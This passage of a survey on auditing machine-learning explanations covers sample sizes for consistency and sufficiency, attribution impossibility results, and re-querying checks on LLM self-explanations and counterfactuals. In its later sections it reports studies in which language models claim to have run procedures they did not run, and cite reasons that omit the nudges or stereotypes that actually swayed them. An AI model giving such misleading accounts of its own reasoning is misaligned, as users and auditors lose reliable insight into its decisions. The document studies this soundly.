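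Sufficiency is more demanding, but we can measure it only if we can tell when an explanation applies to a new input. For an anchor or a path through a decision tree, we check whether the input meets the conditions, and for anchors sufficiency equals average precision. A list of LIME or SHAP scores has no such conditions, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyze only the consistency of those methods.

### How many inputs it takes

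To estimate either measure, one takes n random inputs and records the model's output and the explanation for each. For an explanation π, let N(π) be the number of sampled inputs that share it, or, for sufficiency, the number to which it applies. Let N(π, y) be the number of those with output y. The estimate is

M = (1/n) · Σᵢ [N(πᵢ, yᵢ) − 1] / [N(πᵢ) − 1],

where πᵢ and yᵢ are the explanation and output for input i. Subtracting 1 leaves out the input itself. If no other input shares the explanation, the term counts as zero.

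Suppose we estimate consistency from six applicants. Three get the explanation "income under 50", and the model refuses two and approves one. Each refused applicant's decision matches one of the other two, so each contributes ½. The approved applicant's decision matches neither, so that applicant contributes 0. Two more applicants get the explanation "income of 80 or more", and both are approved, so each contributes 1. The sixth has an explanation that nobody else has and contributes 0. The estimate is 3/6, or 0.5. Without the sixth applicant it would be 0.6, so that applicant lowers the estimate even though there is no evidence against their explanation.

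So the estimate tends to be too low until the sample contains most explanations at least twice. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ_π p(π) · exp[−(n − 1) · q(π)] )²,

where p(π) is the share of inputs that get explanation π and q(π) is the share to which it applies. The first term covers the luck of the draw, and the second covers explanations that turn up too rarely in the sample. From this they derive a simpler rule. The mean squared error is at most ε if

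n ≥ range(e) · (12/ε) · log(3/ε),

where range(e) is the number of different explanations. For ε = 0.1, this comes to about 26,000 inputs for 64 possible explanations and 836,000 for 2,048. Even then the promise is modest, since a mean squared error of 0.1 allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their experiment needed far fewer inputs. They trained decision trees on the Adult data and used each tree as both the model and its own explanation, so the true consistency and sufficiency were 1. With 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate after very few inputs, but with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9.

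The simple rule is very loose. In the sum above, no single explanation can contribute more than about 0.37/(n − 1), however common it is. With 2,048 explanations and 4,300 inputs, the sum is therefore at most 0.18, and the mean squared error is at most about 0.03. By the same calculation, an error of 0.1 takes roughly 2,400 inputs rather than 836,000. If all 2,048 leaves were equally common, the expected estimate at 4,300 inputs would be 0.88, close to what the experiment found. An auditor with unlabeled data can therefore plan on a few inputs per possible explanation, as long as the number of possible explanations is limited.

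### Explanations that never repeat

Often it isn't limited. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and compared four ways of highlighting words as an explanation. They estimated the scores from samples of 1,000 reviews:

| What the explainer highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
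| The words chosen by anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Highlighting every word has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, because this model gives the same output for any two reviews with exactly the same words. But no two reviews in the samples had the same words, so every term in the estimate was zero.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can reliably recover consistency and sufficiency from a finite random sample. They compare two explainers for a model that approves exactly half of an infinite population. The first gives everyone a different explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are 1. The second pairs each approved person with a refused one and gives each pair its own explanation, so both scores are 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely not contain both members of any pair, so the auditor sees only people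 with different explanations and cannot tell which explainer produced them.

One remedy is to round explanations so that they repeat. On the Adult data, the estimated consistency of raw SHAP scores was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the scores down to two decimals raised the estimate to 0.11, and rounding to one decimal raised it to 0.95. On a dataset about the scribes of medieval manuscripts, rounding to one decimal gave only 0.05, but keeping just the sign of each score gave 0.71. These results apply to the rounded explanations, so if the lender sends applicants the exact scores, a test of the signs doesn't show how reliable those scores are.

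### Auditing small regions

Another way to get repeats is to look for people who fall under the same explanation, even if their own explanations differ. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out when this is possible. They define a local explanation of input x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that should match the model inside R. For an anchor, R is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and g always returns the same output. LIME and gradients, which use a linear g near x, fit the definition less neatly.

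The local loss is the probability that g and the model disagree on a random member of the population who falls in R. The auditor wants to know how many people get an explanation with a local loss above some limit γ. If R contains only x, the loss is zero, but we learn only the model's output on x.

In their setting, the auditor receives n random people with their outputs and explanations and cannot query the model on other inputs. To test one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people from the sample in that person's region. If the smallest region holds a share λ of the population, finding one more person in it takes 1/λ people on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling evidence from many regions doesn't get around this. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and an explainer for which the procedure gives a wrong estimate with probability at least ⅓ when

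n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the auditor's tolerance for error, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required sample size grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a procedure that works with a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

The lower bound assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, as body weight does, so that the data have no exact repeats. It also requires a tolerance below 1/48, a γ below ⅓ and a λ smaller than the square of the tolerance. The bound is a worst-case result, meaning that some model and explainer will defeat the auditor. It does not establish how hard it is to audit a particular lender.

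Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that regions can be tiny, using a population on three concentric spheres. The model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth. They think anchors on tables with few columns can still be auditable, but they expect explanations of images to have extremely small regions.

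An auditor who can query the model is much better off, because they can draw inputs from a single region and run the model on them. About 600 inputs from the region are enough to estimate the sufficiency of one explanation to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, however small the region is. Realistic inputs are hard to get, though. If the rule covers 1% of applicants, collecting 600 means going through about 60,000 applications. Generating inputs, as the anchors algorithm does, is quicker, but the results are less realistic. According to Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, people who distrust the lender and can't query its model have no option except an outside auditor with more access.

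### Scores without a region

Their theorems leave out SHAP, because it isn't clear what region a set of Shapley values would describe. People still use the values to draw conclusions about nearby inputs. For example, an applicant whose income has a positive Shapley value may conclude that more income would raise the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. The result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of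 the output along a line from a baseline input to the actual one.

If a model has only one feature, the only score a complete method can give it is the output at x minus the average output on the baseline. Suppose two credit models use only income, and each returns 0.5 at income 35 and averages 0.3 over the baseline population. Income gets a score of +0.2 in both, so nobody can tell the models apart from the score. Yet near 35, one model's output could rise with income while the other's falls, if differences elsewhere keep the averages equal.

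The theorem extends this to many features. Say that someone uses the score to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near x. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the behavior when it is there, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out when it isn't, each for the least favorable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip does as well as that.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature varies continuously around x and that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood of x being considered. They also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near x with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal how the output changes.

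The theorem is about the worst-case model, so the scores could still work on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

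*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from nearly opposite assumptions. It proves that separate scores for single features cannot capture some very simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups of features can capture these functions.

Running the model on changed inputs answers these questions directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. By a formula that Bilodeau and colleagues derive, five random queries have a 92% chance of revealing such an effect. For ten features that may change together, the same chance requires about 20,000 queries. Their method never gives a false positive, because it reports an effect only when a query has produced one.

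### A different population, a different winner

A good score on one sample may not carry over to other people. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into two populations. Each person who earned at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of going into the first, and everyone else had a 25% chance. They measured the consistency of four explainers in both populations, after rounding where necessary. All four scored differently in the two populations. Anchors scored highest in the first (0.934), and SHAP scored highest in the second (0.885).

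These two numbers are not directly comparable because they come from different populations. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn at most $50,000, so the first population was roughly 90% low earners and the second was about evenly split. If the model's predictions follow the same proportions, an explainer that gave everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of about 0.83 in the first population and 0.5 in the second. SHAP's 0.885 is therefore further above its baseline than the 0.934 for anchors.

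A lender that moves into a new region should test its explanations again on applicants from there, even if it hasn't changed the model or the explainer. Dasgupta and colleagues advise against using an explainer in practice without checking it on the population it will serve. Since the test needs no true labels, the lender can run it as soon as the first applications come in.

### Reasons in free text

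When a language model explains a decision in ordinary sentences, it is often unclear which other inputs the explanation covers. Suppose the model refuses a loan and writes "Your debt was above 10." We could test this on other applicants with large debts, but it is unclear which of them the explanation applies to.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend sufficiency to explanations of any form. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output, judged over the other inputs that could have had the same explanation. They prove that if inputs with the same explanation can have different outputs, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, our loan model refuses everyone with a debt above 10 unless their income is at least 80.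 An explanation that cites only the debt is sufficient in a town where nobody earns that much, because everyone with a debt above 10 is refused. It is insufficient in a wealthy suburb, where some people with the same debt earn enough to avoid refusal. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution of inputs it refers to.

Nguyen and colleagues have the language model supply the inputs. To compute their measure, SCSuff (for "self-consistent sufficiency"), they give the model only its explanation for an earlier answer and prompt it to write other inputs that would fit. They then run the model on each new input and compare the distribution of outputs with the original one, using a measure from information theory. If the model explains a rejection with "Your debt was above 10" but then approves four of the ten applicants it invents to fit that explanation,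 the explanation left out something that affected the decision. Researchers don't need to suspect a particular bias in advance. Where Nguyen and colleagues could also test for a specific influence, the results agreed with SCSuff.

The researchers found the explanations generally insufficient. The sufficiency scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy and the uncertainty of its outputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity at the last token, so it may be possible to flag bad explanations without running the whole procedure.

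In slides about the work, Nguyen and colleagues call this a favorable setting for the models, which makes the poor scores more convincing. The model chose the test cases itself, and its outputs on them still didn't fit its explanation. A good score would be weaker evidence, because a model might write ten near-copies of the original applicant and refuse them all, and a real applicant with a high income would learn very little from that.

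*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks language models to choose the three factors that mattered most from a fixed list. It then keeps one factor, removes the other changeable information from the application, and records how often the output stays the same. The three cited factors were not reliably the three strongest by this measure. But an application with nearly everything removed is unusual, and a factor that determines the output there may not do so in complete applications. Scores from this test and from SCSuff can therefore differ for the same explanation without either being wrong.

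### Querying a cheaper model

Tests and explanations that require thousands of queries are cheap to run on a small classifier but expensive on a large language model. LIME may need to run the model 1,000 times for one explanation. At that rate, explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o takes 50,000 runs and costs more than $100. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) run a cheaper model instead and use the result to explain the expensive one.

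Querying a cheap model in place of the target gives up the main advantage of querying, because the recorded outputs are no longer the target's own. A test sample is therefore needed to check whether they are informative about the target. Liu and colleagues check in two stages. Once for each task, they take up to 50 inputs on which the two models agree and build two explanations for each, one from the cheap model and one from the target. They measure how well both explanations predict the target's outputs on altered copies of the input. The cheap model passes if a statistical test indicates that its explanations reach, on average, at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. After that, they first query the target once for each new input. If the two models give the same answer, they use the cheap model's explanation. Otherwise, they build the explanation by querying the target.

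With GPT-4o as the target, this cut the cost by 90.5% on average. Liu and colleagues report "over 90% fidelity", meaning over 90% of the fidelity of an explanation built from the target itself. For example, on multiple-choice exam questions, LIME explanations from one of Alibaba's small Qwen models predicted GPT-4o's outputs on 80.8% of the altered copies, compared with 88.0% for explanations from GPT-4o's own outputs.

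The check on each input is weak by itself, since two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. The check on the task compares the models' behavior around each input, but only on average, so a cheap model can pass and still give a misleading explanation of a particular answer. The procedure also computes a new 95% confidence interval after every input and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, which raises the rate of wrong decisions above the nominal 5%. This did little harm in the experiments. Of the cheap models that passed, 98.9% passed correctly, and the explanations from the others still had over 89% of the target's own fidelity on average. Liu and colleagues expect small models to match large ones less well on tasks that require difficult reasoning, so the method would have to use the expensive model more often on those tasks.

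## Checking self-explanations by querying again

Explaining GPT-4o through a cheaper model uses real outputs, but they come from the wrong model. A self-explanation comes from the right model, but nobody has run that model to check what the explanation claims. Suppose a language model acting as the lender writes, "An income of 38 would have been enough." It generated this sentence as it generates any text, by picking likely words given the conversation so far. Unlike in a counterfactual search, nobody has run the model on an income of 38.

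Language models sometimes describe running a procedure that they did not run. Teofili and colleagues asked three models about their importance scores and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME and gave the formula for weighting the altered copies of the input, although in several replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Running LIME would have taken many extra queries, and there were none. Claude 4.6 Sonnet described a rule of thumb that gave a field a positive score if the two records differed there, and its replies stated that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B described a different method from one record to the next.

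Still, "an income of 38 would have been enough" is a claim about an output, so one more query can test it. The claim is false because the lender's threshold is 40.

### A second session

Madsen and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure in 2024. In one of their examples, a model reads a résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The user then asks for an edit of five words or less that would change the answer to yes. The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The user opens a new session, pastes in the edited résumé, and repeats the original question. If the answer is now yes, the counterfactual passes.

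The new session matters because a chat model conditions on everything earlier in the conversation. If the request for a "yes" is still there, the model may answer yes because of the request rather than the degree.

The same procedure works for lists of important words, provided the prompt defines importance in a testable way. Madsen and colleagues asked for the most important words in a film review, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". They replaced each listed word with a tag marking it as redacted and asked for the sentiment again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list passed if the model could no longer classify the review. In a third version, which they called redaction, the model blanked out the words itself. These checks don't require probabilities or confidence scores. Huang and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT for numerical confidence and importance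 scores and found them poorly calibrated.

They ran the check on five then-current models: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The four tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI and MCTest), and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). They kept only inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one could be asked to make it negative and pass the check without changing a word.

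The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon's did poorly on every task. Lists of important words from the larger Llama 2 passed on RTE and bAbI but not on the other two tasks, while those from the smaller Llama 2 and Falcon did very badly. Mistral, although small, was far better than every other model at listing the important words in film reviews. The larger Llama 2 scored almost the same with redaction as with word lists, and the larger Falcon did best with redaction on film reviews and MCTest. Even on film reviews alone, the most reliable kind of explanation differed by model, with counterfactuals best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon.

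Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the procedure. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as its main test, and Kalyvas and colleagues adapted it for their study of model size.

Madsen and colleagues consider a failure less informative than a pass, since a different prompt might have produced a better explanation. They therefore varied the wording for the larger Llama 2, and the results barely changed. In the standard prompt, they requested an edit "such that the sentiment is positive", which is about the review itself. In two other versions, they requested an edit such that *you* (the model) or *a human* would classify the review as positive, and this made little difference. A model can therefore pass using general information about what makes a film review positive, without any special information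 about itself. Madsen and colleagues accept that if a model imitates people well enough both when classifying and when editing, its explanations will be consistent with its behavior.

A pass can also be very uninformative. One reviewer complained that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was awful, looked as if it took place in America and gave its hero an Irish accent. Llama 2 was asked to make as few edits as possible, but it wrote a new paragraph calling the film thrilling and a must-see. The model classified this paragraph as positive, so the counterfactual passed. But almost everything had changed, so the pass doesn't show which complaints had led the model to classify the original review as negative.

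### Edits that miss

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The arithmetic problems were the hardest, because an edit had to produce one particular number. In one problem, a man puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, when 3.5 would have worked. The answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a new session the model answered 26. Most models gave the intended answer to fewer than one in ten of their revised arithmetic problems.

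They also tested the counterfactuals without starting a fresh session. One dataset describes people from the US census, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. In a fresh session, 67% of the counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% of those from Mistral Small 24B got the intended answer. With the earlier conversation still in context, both figures rose to 99%. On a set of hypothetical decisions on matters such as loans and medical treatment, keeping the conversation in context lowered Llama's figure from 90% to 77%. An auditor who queries the model again in the same chat is therefore partly measuring the effect of the earlier conversation.

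Kalyvas and colleagues tested whether the problem goes away as models get bigger by comparing ten models from two families on film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often a model's edit changed its own answer when the prompt only asked for a minimal edit.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
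| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all their settings, each doubling in model size went with an average gain of about 12 percentage points, but the gains were not always steady. On film reviews, nearly all of Llama's gain came by 8 billion parameters. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to explanation. A tiny model that calls almost every review negative will score close to zero however good its edits are, because no edit can change its answer.

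On the whole, the evidence suggests that larger models do better, although Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to do better than the larger ones. In their own figures for the census and decision tasks, the larger Llama and Gemma models did much better than the smaller ones, and only the Mistral pair showed the reverse.

Kalyvas and colleagues tried having the model first list the words that caused its answer and then change only those. This made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important. But for the largest Qwen model, the explanations were less often true, since the edits changed its answer less often (83% of the time on film reviews instead of 94%).

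### Close or correct, but rarely both

An edit that changes the answer may still be far larger than necessary, and one more query can't reveal this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) could check for it in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* because they used tasks small enough to query the model on every possible input. In the first task, the model predicts from age (80 values) and education (24 levels) whether someone earns more than $50,000, which gives 1,920 inputs. The other two tasks, on house prices (1,600 inputs) and heart disease (1,936 inputs), have four features each.

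Once the model has answered for every input, finding the nearest counterfactual is a matter of looking it up. Let z be the original input, z′ the model's proposed counterfactual and z* the nearest input that really does get the other answer. The excess distance is

d(z, z′) − d(z, z*).

The distance d is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. An excess of 0.42 therefore means the proposal changed the features, on average, by 42% of their range more than necessary.

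Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all the proposals were valid, but most changed the input much more than necessary. All of o3's proposals changed its answer, with an average excess of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of proposals were the nearest counterfactual.

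When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the proposed changes were often too small. On the income task, the share that changed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. The valid ones were now very close to the nearest counterfactual, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, but they tended to come from inputs that were already near the threshold. Exact hits rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task.

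The two failures harm people differently. Our refused applicant, with an income of 35, learns almost nothing from "an income of 200 would have been enough", although it is true. "An income of 37 would have been enough" would be more useful if it were true, but it is false, and the applicant may spend a year raising their income to 37 before finding out. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Mayne gives a medical example in which a clinician prescribes drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly because the model's output gave a small reduction as sufficient. The patient's predicted risk stays the same, and a better explanation might have suggested a different treatment.

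Poor arithmetic was not enough to explain the failures, since o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials, and the two DeepSeek reasoning models did so in at least 98% of trials. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model produced on house prices. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly but never considered how it would itself answer for the edited house, and it referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

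Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, while Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong link with size. Both can be right, because the smallest model in the first study had 27 billion parameters, and performance in the second study had largely levelled off by that size. The second study also measured a counterfactual's closeness by how much of the original text it kept, since a model can't be queried on every possible film review to find the nearest one. In a film review, replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change the answer of almost any competent classifier, but a model can't use general knowledge like this to work out whether its own threshold for a house is 4,000 or 6,000 square feet.

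### Checking before answering

A second query can be used to catch false counterfactuals before anyone sees the explanation. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The counterfactuals written by the models did not always change the answer, so the researchers sampled several candidates, increasing the randomness of the model's output to vary them, and kept those that passed the check. They also give a formula for how many tries to expect. As a rough guide, if each try has an independent 40% chance of being valid, six tries will produce at least one valid counterfactual about 95% of the time. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP.

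This restores the guarantee by construction, because the procedure is now a search. The language model only proposes candidates, and the procedure uses the model's recorded outputs to select the valid ones. It can also keep only the closest valid candidate.

Sampling and checking does not help with the other kind of explanation that Randl and colleagues studied, in which the model is asked to quote the phrase that most influenced it. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), tested such quotations on 200 food recall notices and 200 excerpts from film reviews, using two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. The researchers masked the input a fifth at a time, starting once with the parts the explanation marked as important and once with the rest. If the explanation is faithful, the answer should change early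 in the first case and late in the second. The quotations often matched what human annotators marked, but they did not fully reflect the models' decisions. Randl and colleagues conclude that a quotation is the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with methods that search for counterfactuals by querying the model. They used ten record-matching datasets and three models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. When an explanation could change whole fields of a record, such as the model name of a camera, self-generated counterfactuals had a validity of 0.63 to 0.81, and the search methods scored 0.82 to 1. One search method, CERTA, which copies values from another record until the answer flips, scored 1 on every dataset with every model. Some search scores were below 1 because a search can fail to find a valid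 counterfactual, whereas a model asked to explain itself always produces a candidate.

The researchers tested importance scores by removing the highest-scored features first and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy fell, using a summary number where lower is better. Self-explanations scored 0.15 to 0.32 on whole fields, while the search-based methods stayed below 0.1. The researchers also compared each model's importance scores with its counterfactuals, which required no further queries, because one would expect a counterfactual to change the fields that scored highly. On average, fewer than half of the fields that a model changed in its counterfactual were among those it had scored highest, and for single words the share was 5% or less. Some disagreement is normal because scoring highly and being changed in a counterfactual are different properties, but the search-based methods agreed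 with each other much better.

The searches needed many queries to do this, so Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid called ELLMER. It asks the model for important features under three different prompts, and the search then changes only the features that come up most often. ELLMER nearly matched the full searches while using a tenth to a hundredth of the text. Even an unreliable self-explanation can be a good guide to which features to test, as long as the search still checks its results by querying the model.

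### When the same question gets a different answer

All these checks assume that a changed answer comes from the changed input. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that language models break this assumption in several ways, so existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Removing a comma can change the answer. A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, for example by still predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. Edited text may be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or it may carry traces of the model's own style, which models tend to favor.

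Repeating the query removes most of the errors caused by randomness. Suppose the language model acting as lender refuses the edited application 90% of the time. A single query will wrongly confirm the counterfactual one time in ten, but the majority of five independent queries will do so less than 1% of the time. In the published studies, randomness also seems too small to explain the results. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them with randomized outputs. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every wording. Teofili and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and their scores varied by less than 5%.

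A model's decision can depend on a comma, and a counterfactual can show this accurately. If removing the comma from a loan application gets it approved, the applicant would like to know. But the result holds only for that exact text, and readers will naturally assume it covers similar texts too. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity separately. For instance, one could have the model paraphrase the application without changing any facts. If that also changes the answer, the style of the counterfactual edit may have caused the original change.

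Their point about stored knowledge applies mainly to word lists. If a model still calls a review negative after the listed words are removed, its claim that nobody could determine the sentiment without them was false, whatever the model used instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that such a result can count as evidence against the explanation. Passing the check is less conclusive, since a model might answer "unknown" only because the text is full of gaps. Randl and colleagues also masked the unimportant words, which shows whether it matters which words are missing.

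A word list can fail this check even if the listed words influenced the model's answer. Suppose a review calls a film "awful" in one sentence and "the worst in years" in another, and the model lists only "awful". With that word removed, the second sentence is still enough for a negative verdict, so the list fails even though "awful" may have influenced the original answer.

### True statements and real reasons

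Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine the process that produced the answer. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. To show how little the existing tests have in common, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got different results from different tests.

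Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how the answer and the explanation depend on the input, and needs no hand-made edits. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer, which gives one profile. It then does the same for every piece of the explanation and combines the results into a second profile. The score is higher when the two profiles are more alike. The method limits computation by sampling only 101 combinations for an input of 50 pieces.

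CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, but it does not check what the explanation claims. Suppose the answer "refuse" depends almost entirely on the applicant's stated income. The explanation "Your debt was too high" would get a low score if it depended almost entirely on the stated debt. But "Your income was too high" might depend on the income just as the refusal does, and could score well despite being absurd. Parcalabescu and Frank classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency too, and describe it as a small step toward measuring faithfulness. Using it, they found that models trained for chat were more self-consistent than the versions without that training. They could neither detect nor rule out an effect of model size.

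The objection is weaker against counterfactuals than against other explanations. "With an income of 40, I would have approved the loan" is a statement about the model's output, so querying the model again with that income tests it directly. If the model approves the loan, the statement is true, whether the model produced it through introspection, general knowledge or luck. The objection does apply when someone reads the statement as the reason for the refusal.

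For example, the model's explanation might be that an income of 45 and a debt of 5 would have led to approval. The statement passes the check, and our applicant starts paying down the debt. Two more queries would have shown that the debt was irrelevant, since the model approves at income 45 with the debt still at 8, and refuses at income 35 with the debt at 5.

Changing one input at a time helps show what the answer depends on, but only among the inputs someone thinks to change. A language model acting as the lender might refuse the applicant because of a low income combined with a foreign-sounding name, and approve if either were different. The explanation "An income of 40 would have been enough" would then pass every time the applicant tested it, without revealing that the name also mattered.

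## Inserting a known influence

Someone who suspects that names affect a language model's decisions can give it an application with no name, then give it the same application with a foreign-sounding name in a new session. If the model approves the first and refuses the second, the name made the difference, because nothing else in the application changed. If the explanation of the refusal mentions only a low income, it leaves out something that affected the decision.

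The tester doesn't need to know anything else about how the model decides. Researchers usually call the inserted element a cue or a hint. The disclosure rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue, among cases where the cue changed the answer.

### Nudges and stray adjectives

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions with a nudge toward one answer. The nudge might be a remark that the user thought this answer was right, or a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The nudges often changed the answer, but the written reasoning supported the new answer on other grounds and did not mention the nudge.

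In another task, Turpin and colleagues asked models to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation that invited a stereotype. They added weak evidence about each person, such as what the person was doing or saying, so that either choice could look slightly more reasonable. The models sometimes followed the stereotype but cited the evidence as their reason.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) inserted ordinary words instead of suggested answers. The researchers used human-written explanations to train versions of T5, a small language model, to classify short texts and explain each classification in a sentence. One text described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the model had to decide whether the statement "A tall person in a suit" was true, false or uncertain. It chose uncertain, because not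 all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became false, which is reasonable because the man's suit is black, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

To find words that would change the answer, they trained a second model to suggest insertions and tried random adjectives and adverbs. Each method tried up to 16 insertions per test case, and the two methods together changed the answer at least once in 57% to 67% of cases. Among those cases, the explanation left out at least one influential insertion in 49% to 58% of sentence pairs like the one about the suit, and in 74% to 88% of cases from two tests of common sense. One omission was enough for a case to count, so the omission rate per insertion was probably lower.

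In half of their setups, the model explained an answer it was given, and in the other half it wrote the explanation without seeing an answer. Explanations written for a given answer were more faithful in most comparisons, but not all.

Atanasova and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't involve inserting anything. They built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the model gave the same answer. For example, the model explained an "uncertain" verdict by stating that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second sentence followed from the first. Of the explanations that the researchers could convert into new inputs, about a fifth failed the test for sentence pairs, and 23% to 40% failed on one of the common-sense tasks.

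### Models trained to reason

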